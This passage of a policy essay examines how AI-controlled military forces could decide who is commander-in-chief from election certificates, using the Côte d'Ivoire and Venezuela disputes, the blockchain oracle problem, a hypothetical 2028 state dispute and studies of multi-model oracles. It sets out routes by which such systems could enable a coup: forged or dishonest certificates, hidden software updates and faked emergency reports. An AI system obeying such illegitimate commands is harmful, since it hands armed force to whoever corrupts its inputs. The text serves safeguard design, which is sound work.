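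Côte d'Ivoire also had a third certifier, the UN's special representative. The country's leaders had accepted a UN role as part of the peace process after a civil war, and in 2007 the Security Council gave the representative the job of certifying the election. Choi Young-jin, who held the post in 2010, had his own copies of the tally sheets. He certified Ouattara's victory and said Ouattara would have won even if the complaints from Gbagbo's side had been upheld. The African Union and the West African regional bloc also recognised Ouattara.

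Gbagbo and Ouattara both took the presidential oath on 4 December. The conflict that followed killed about 3,000 people before Gbagbo's capture in April 2011. In May the Constitutional Council proclaimed Ouattara President on the basis of the same election. Someone who always followed the country's highest certifying body would therefore have obeyed Gbagbo in December and Ouattara in May.

### Venezuela's missing tallies

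Venezuela had only one official winner. Its electoral council proclaimed Maduro, the sitting President, the day after the vote and updated the national totals on 2 August. Unlike after earlier elections, the council did not publish results for individual polling stations, and it blamed a cyberattack. On 22 August the supreme court, acting at Maduro's request, said it had examined the election material and confirmed his victory. The court did not publish the polling-station results either.

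The opposition could check the result because each voting machine printed a tally sheet and party witnesses were entitled to copies. Its volunteers collected the sheets, scanned them and put them online. The sheets showed González with about 7.3 million votes and Maduro with 3.3 million. They covered most of the machines, so the votes on the missing sheets could not plausibly have closed a gap of four million.

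Maduro's government called the sheets forgeries. A panel of UN experts examined a small sample and found that all had the security features of original tally sheets. It also criticised the electoral council for announcing a winner without publishing detailed results. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had sent observers, reported that it could not verify the official figures and that the election had not met international standards. The evidence that González won is strong, and the electoral council could easily have rebutted it if it had held tallies showing otherwise.

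Maduro nevertheless began a new term in January 2025. A year later, American forces captured him and took him to New York to face narco-terrorism charges. Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026) reports that he has asked the judge to dismiss the charges, arguing that he is immune as a head of state. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, is now acting president. Her claim to the post depends on his, and therefore on the 2024 proclamation. On 29 October 2026 she promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but, according to Martinez's *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date* (2026), did not say when they would take place.

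### Genuine certificates and correct ones

A certificate is genuine if the authorised body issued it in the proper form, and correct if it names the person legally entitled to the office. Maduro's proclamation was genuine because the authorised body issued it, but it was almost certainly incorrect. The opposition's count was probably correct, but it was not a certificate, because a political party has no power to proclaim a President. In Côte d'Ivoire, the same Council issued genuine proclamations for both candidates within six months, so at least one was incorrect.

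A seal or digital signature can show that a certificate is genuine, but not that its contents are true. In the United States, for example, a governor who certified the loser could put false vote totals on a properly sealed certificate as easily as false names. To find the error, someone would have to compare those totals with the county and precinct results, and perhaps with the paper ballots.

Whether a formal document is correct can also depend on facts that no election record contains. A declaration under section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment could carry eight genuine signatures and still be wrong about the President's health. The Vice President would then command the armed forces while Congress considered the evidence, for up to three weeks.

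## What changes when a machine acts on the certificate

An officer and a machine would rely on the same election documents, so the choice between them depends partly on which would use them better. A machine that checks digital signatures would be much less likely than an officer to accept a forgery. But it would be no better at detecting an error in a genuine certificate, and it would probably perform worse if the expected document never arrived.

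### The oracle problem

Programmers know this difficulty from blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement with nobody in charge. A program on a blockchain can hold money and pay it out automatically when a condition is met. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) mentions insurance that pays when a flight is late. The program can't check the flight itself, so it depends on a data service, called an oracle, to report the delay. If the oracle wrongly reports a delay, the program pays anyway.

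A program that acts on an outside fact is only as reliable as whoever reports the fact to it. This is known as the oracle problem. Caldarelli (2025) argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that it persists because it concerns knowledge more than technology. A blockchain can protect a record from tampering once it is stored, but it cannot determine whether the record was true to begin with.

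Forces that relied on certification would have the same problem. In the certificates version, the oracles would be the governors and the mayor of the District of Columbia. In the declaration and noon versions, they would be the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate. The machines could check who had sent each entry, but they would have to rely on those officials' reports for everything that happened earlier, from the polling stations to the joint session.

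Recent designs for military AI deal with a later step, when orders pass down from the top. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, recommends that an AI agent accept only instructions it can trace to an authenticated source in the chain of command, and log all of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which draws on Australian defence policy, proposes passing authority down the chain as digital credentials, each narrower than the one above it, so that a captain could not command a whole division's drones by pretending to be a general.

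In a design like this, however, every credential derives from a single credential at the top. If the system recorded the wrong person as President there, that person's orders would pass every check further down.

### A valid signature on a false statement

To enter a certificate, a governor would sign it digitally. Software would use the governor's secret key to compute a long number from the text. Anyone with the matching public key could check the number, and the check would fail if even one name or digit had been changed. A successful check would show that someone with the governor's key signed this exact text, but not that the signer was the governor or that the text is true.

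A break-in at DigiNotar in 2011 showed what can happen when the wrong person can sign certificates. Intruders used the Dutch company's systems to issue hundreds of the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine sites. These were for sites that did not belong to the intruders, including Google's, and someone used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Browsers accepted it because the signature was valid. Once the break-in became public, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. This disrupted some Dutch government websites, and the company went bankrupt.

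The browser makers could stop accepting DigiNotar's certificates because website owners could buy certificates from other companies. But a state has only one official who can certify its electors, so a machine that stopped accepting that official's certificates would discard the votes of everyone in the state.

An authorised signer who lies is harder to deal with. Caldarelli notes that a cryptographic proof can show that nobody altered the data in transit, but not that the data was true to begin with. He thinks this hardly matters for university degrees, because it would be absurd for MIT to sign a false one. A governor has a much stronger motive to sign a false certificate if it would win the presidency for their party.

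A more capable machine could check more than the signature, for instance by comparing the governor's totals with those the counties had published. Caldarelli expects AI to help with this kind of checking, although the AI would still depend on inputs it could not verify. The larger problem is that a machine allowed to reject a genuine certificate would have the power to judge elections.

In 2024, the betting site Polymarket allowed its oracle to use more than official results. According to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*, bets on the Venezuelan election were to be settled mainly on official information, but a consensus of credible reporting could also be used. The electoral council named Nicolás Maduro the winner. UMA, the service that resolves Polymarket's disputes, chose Edmundo González, and CriptoNoticias reports that the site paid the people who had bet on him.

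UMA was probably right about how Venezuelans had voted. But an armed force with the same freedom would in effect choose the President. In December 2020 it would have had to decide how much weight to give the false report about voting machines in Antrim County.

### Which weak points would remain

If the machines do not look behind the certificate, automation affects the weak points of certification in different ways.

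| Weak point | Effect of automation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Forged papers | Mostly removes it | A forger would need a secret key, although a thief or hacker might get one |
| A dishonest certifier | Passes it on | The signature would be genuine, so the machines would accept it |
| Delay | Makes it worse | Officers can work out who is acting President, but a machine without its document keeps the old commander or has none |
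| Conflicting court orders | Makes it worse | Officers can wait for a higher court, but a machine would apply whatever priority its designers had chosen |
| Congress refusing to count a state's votes | Passes it on, except in the certificates version | The machines would follow the resulting declaration; the certificates version would ignore Congress |
| A vacancy in mid-term | Makes it worse | The election documents would go on naming a President who had died or resigned |

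Automation helps most against forgery, which was the smallest danger in 2020 because the plan to overturn the election depended on persuading Vice President Pence. The version that uses the certificates would have bypassed him. In the other two versions, the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate would enter the result the Vice President declared. If a Vice President declared a result in defiance of both chambers, they would have to decide whether to sign it, and the machines would follow their decision.

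Conflicting court orders would be a problem even for a well-designed machine. If it always followed the latest order, each side would look for a judge willing to rule just before the deadline. If it followed only the highest court, it might wait indefinitely for a ruling.

Designers could reduce the problem of vacancies by letting the machines accept other documents, such as a President's resignation or a declaration under section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. But each addition gives more people a way to change the commander. If the machines accepted section 4 declarations, a Vice President and eight department heads could take control of the forces within minutes, and the machines could not verify whether the President was ill.

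### State X from 13 December to 20 January

A hypothetical dispute shows how much the choice of document matters. Suppose that state X's 16 electors decide the 2028 election, in which the outgoing President is not a candidate. The governor certifies candidate A's electors on 13 December. After a recount, a court orders a new certificate on 18 December, and the governor certifies candidate B's electors the same day. B's electors vote on 19 December, and the Vice President declares B elected on 6 January.

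| Dates | Certificates version obeys | Declaration version obeys | Noon version obeys | Lawful commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From X's first certificate on 13 December until its second on 18 December | A | Outgoing President | Outgoing President | Outgoing President |
| From the second certificate until the declaration on 6 January | B | Outgoing President | Outgoing President | Outgoing President |
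| From the declaration until noon on 20 January | B | B | Outgoing President | Outgoing President |
| From noon on 20 January | B | B | B | B |

Only the noon version keeps the forces under the lawful commander throughout. Under the certificates version, A commands the forces for five days while a court decides whether A won, and A never becomes President. A could use those days to send machines to the building where officials are recounting the ballots. If designers made the first majority final to avoid sudden changes, A would keep the forces even after B became President.

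A later court order would produce a different mistake. Suppose the voters of X preferred B, but a state court rules for B only on 22 December, after A's electors have voted. The governor obeys and signs a certificate for B's electors, but Congress treats it as too late, counts A's votes and declares A elected. The declaration version would obey A from 6 January, and the noon version would do so from noon on 20 January. The certificates version would switch from A to B on 22 December and would still be obeying B when A lawfully became President.

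The count might also stall. Suppose the court rules in time for B, but Congress has not declared a winner by noon on 20 January, and the Speaker resigns from the House to become acting President. The certificates version would obey B. The noon version would obey nobody until someone entered the Speaker's name. The declaration version would still obey the outgoing President, because the old credentials would lapse only after a declaration. This would be the most dangerous failure of the three, since an outgoing President could keep command by stopping the count.

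In the earlier disputes, an automatic reader would have returned these names:

- **1877:** Samuel Tilden if it added up the certificates of the governors in office when the electors voted, or Rutherford Hayes if it waited for Congress.
- **1961:** John F. Kennedy, although its answer for Hawaii would have changed from Nixon to Kennedy after the recount.
- **2021:** Joe Biden, because no governor had certified the alternate electors.
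- **Venezuela, 2024:** Maduro, who had almost certainly lost.

Human commanders would not necessarily do better than a machine. Venezuela's military leaders backed Maduro even though they could have looked at the opposition's tally sheets. A machine that relied on the official proclamation would have made the same choice, but there would have been no possibility of some units refusing.

### A certificate worth more to corrupt

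Today, courts, Congress and many officers can stop a false certificate before any soldiers act on it. If machines acted on certificates directly, a coup leader would gain much more from a false one, and would have more reason to bribe, threaten or hack the people who issue them.

Attackers have already targeted oracles that control money. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites 41 attacks in 2022 that cost financial services on blockchains more than $400 million. Some oracle designers try to make corruption cost more than it could earn. UMA's token holders vote on disputes and lose some of their tokens if they vote wrongly, and controlling the result would require buying a very large share of the tokens. This defense would not work for governors, because no deposit they could put down would match the value of commanding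 the American armed forces.

A better protection is to have several computers read the certificates independently. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a common arrangement in which a committee of computers collects the same information separately, perhaps from different sources, and a rule combines their reports. One computer could take the certificates from the governors, another from the National Archives, and a third from the copies that electors send to federal judges. An attacker who broke into the Archives' system would still have to deal with the other two sources.

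*Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025) lists several ways such arrangements fail, including that the people running an oracle may collude with an outsider and that readers may copy one another to save effort. If all three readers used the Archives' website, they would amount to one reader. Even independent readers would not help against a dishonest governor, because every copy of the certificate would carry the same false result.

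Designers could instead add news organisations that judge the election result independently. Polymarket did this for the 2024 American election. Its main market would settle when the Associated Press, Fox and NBC all named the same winner. If they disagreed, the site would wait and pay out on whoever was inaugurated (Fortune, 2024). An army could not use that fallback, because who gets inaugurated may depend on whom the army obeys. This design would also give news organisations influence over who commands the army.

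Relying on foreign governments would be no better. GZERO Media's *US declares Edmundo González rightful winner of Venezuela election* reports that the United States named González the winner within days of the vote. Few Americans would want other countries to help identify their own commander-in-chief.

In wartime, each additional reader is another target for an enemy to jam or destroy. If all three must agree, losing one prevents the transfer of command. If two are enough, the system can survive a loss, but an attacker has to corrupt only two. Losing a reader would matter little in an ordinary transition, because engineers would have almost two weeks after the declaration to repair a broken link. After a strike on Washington that killed the President, they might have only a few minutes.

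### Control of the software before noon

Until noon on 20 January, the outgoing President also commands the people who maintain the machines' software. Months before the election, an update that looked like routine maintenance could change the keys the machines accept, the clock they use or the rule itself. A President who wants human soldiers to ignore the end of the term has to persuade them, and they can all learn from the news that it has ended.

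Current policy offers little protection. NSPM-11, the memorandum on military AI, requires companies to get federal approval for material changes, but the officials who would approve them work for the President.

Companies are also less able to refuse a change. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier that refused to install an update because it thought the update was part of a coup could expect similar treatment.

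The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not be enough by itself because, as Forethought points out, the department could rescind it at any time. A safeguard against the outgoing President would have to be in a statute.

The best such safeguard would divide authority over changes. To stop insiders from tampering with AI models, Forethought recommends that separate teams control different stages of development, several people review all the code, and developers store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places. A fingerprint is a number computed from the model, and it changes if anyone alters the model. Congress could apply the same idea to the part of the software that recognises the commander. The Clerk, the Secretary and a federal court could each hold a fingerprint of that part, and the machines could reject any change to it unless two of the three had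 approved the change.

This would make a secret change much harder. But someone would have to inspect the machines to confirm that the fingerprint still matched, and the President's subordinates control access to them. A change elsewhere in the software might also bypass the protected part. The arrangement could face a constitutional challenge too. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an officer it can remove. Approving changes to military software looks more like executive work than recording the result of a count does, so the courts might prefer someone other than the Clerk and the Secretary to hold the keys.

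Divided control would also slow a military that wants to adapt quickly. Vincent reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command's mission, as described in the memo setting out its timetable, includes building unmanned systems rapidly and finding ways to "operationalize adaptation". If an enemy learned to hijack a type of drone, engineers would want to install a fix within hours, but a freeze on all updates from election day to inauguration would leave the flaw open for up to 74 days.

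A freeze limited to the recognition software would be much less disruptive. But an enemy could do the most damage through that software, and an urgent repair would need approval from officials who might be unreachable. A sensible compromise would let commanders disconnect the affected machines at once while they waited for approval, though the country would have to fight without those machines in the meantime.

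Congress will have an early chance to set such a rule when the team preparing the new command consults legislators about its purchasing powers. Rules on who may alter the software would be easier to write into the first contracts than to add once thousands of machines are in service.

### Identical machines and shared mistakes

If a thousand officers had to decide which claimant was President, some would get it wrong, others would hesitate, and many would ask a colleague. A thousand machines running the same program would all give the same answer at once. This would keep the forces united, which is an advantage when the answer is right but leaves nobody in the force to resist when it is wrong.

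AI weapons are especially prone to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They warn that such failures can be hard to detect because people cannot fully inspect how the models reach their decisions. Disputed presidencies are rare and vary widely, so engineers would have few real cases to test against.

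The noon version would avoid some of this risk because it could use a short, fixed check that involves no learned judgement and that engineers can read line by line. But a fixed check can also contain a mistake, such as the wrong rule for what happens if the President-elect dies, and every machine would have the same mistake.

Using several AI models together helps only slightly. Kota gave three language models the same search results and had them decide whether events had happened, using 1,189 questions from the betting market Kalshi, about a third of them on politics or elections. The best model alone was right 82.42% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.43% of the time.

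If three models as accurate as Kota's best one had made their mistakes independently, a simple majority vote would have been wrong only about 8% of the time. Kota's weighted vote was wrong about 17% of the time, largely because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Letting the models debate raised the error rate to about 24%, as models with confident wrong answers led others to abandon correct ones.

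Newer models would probably do better, and reading a signed certificate is easier than judging an event from news reports. But better models could still all make the same mistakes, particularly if they were trained on similar material and given the same documents.

Forethought wants autonomous weapons to come from several suppliers and run different companies' AI, so that one compromised supplier could not enable a coup. In a memorandum, the White House also calls for agencies to buy advanced models from multiple vendors. But it tells military and intelligence agencies to set up exchanges for sharing AI models, which could put one model into many different systems.

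Variety also creates a danger, because if machines from one supplier recognised A as commander and machines from another recognised B, each claimant would have an army. A force with several certificate readers therefore needs a single rule for handling disagreements between them. The safest rule is probably that no machine changes commander until people have settled the matter, though the old credentials should still expire at noon.

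### Waiting periods and human confirmation

Kota proposes something similar for betting markets. The system would settle a question automatically only when all three models agreed with high confidence, and would send the rest to people. In the experiment, this method settled 47% of the questions with 97.87% accuracy, or about a dozen mistakes in 560 answers. A betting site might tolerate a dozen wrong payouts, but even one such mistake about the presidency would be unacceptable.

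Automation saves money in betting because a site has thousands of questions to settle. A new presidential term begins only once every four years, so people could check every scheduled transfer at very little cost. Speed is also a weak reason to leave them out, because the noon version would have the declaration almost fourteen days before it was needed.

Those fourteen days could serve as a challenge period. UMA accepts a reported result if nobody disputes it within a set time, between two hours and two days. About 1.5% of reports are disputed, and a vote settles each dispute within two to four days. A military system could publish the name it recorded on 6 January, and officials could check for a wrong name, a stolen key or a missing court order before the credentials became active. The wait would not reduce readiness, because the outgoing President would still be in command.

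The checkers would need real power to stop a mistake. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a "human in the loop" is too weak a safeguard. It says people must be able to see what a system's output was based on and reject that output without breaking the system. Difficult cases must go automatically to more senior reviewers, and no output may trigger the use of force by itself. A screen that gave an official only a name and a "confirm" button would not meet that standard, but one that showed the certificates, the electors' votes and the record of the joint session might.

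Designers would also have to decide what happens if the officials do nothing. If the new credentials need their approval, a few frightened or disloyal officials could leave the forces without a commander. The credentials could instead become active unless the officials object, but then the same people could let a false result through by staying silent. Activation by default seems better for an ordinary transfer, because the declaration is usually right, and when it is, an outgoing President would gain nothing by intimidating officials into silence. It would be safer if an objection required several people from different branches of government, so that one presidential appointee could not block the transfer.

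These safeguards do the most harm when the commander-in-chief changes unexpectedly. If an attack killed the President, even UMA's shortest waiting period of two hours would be far too long, since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Machines could go on intercepting missiles and defending bases under orders they already had, but they could not accept a new plan from the Vice President until someone had confirmed the succession. An enemy who knew this would have another reason to attack the President.

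Military planners would probably insist on a faster route for emergencies, with fewer readers of the certificate, no waiting and perhaps a single officer to confirm the new commander. A coup leader could try to use that route by falsely reporting an attack or by reporting a President's death that nobody had verified.
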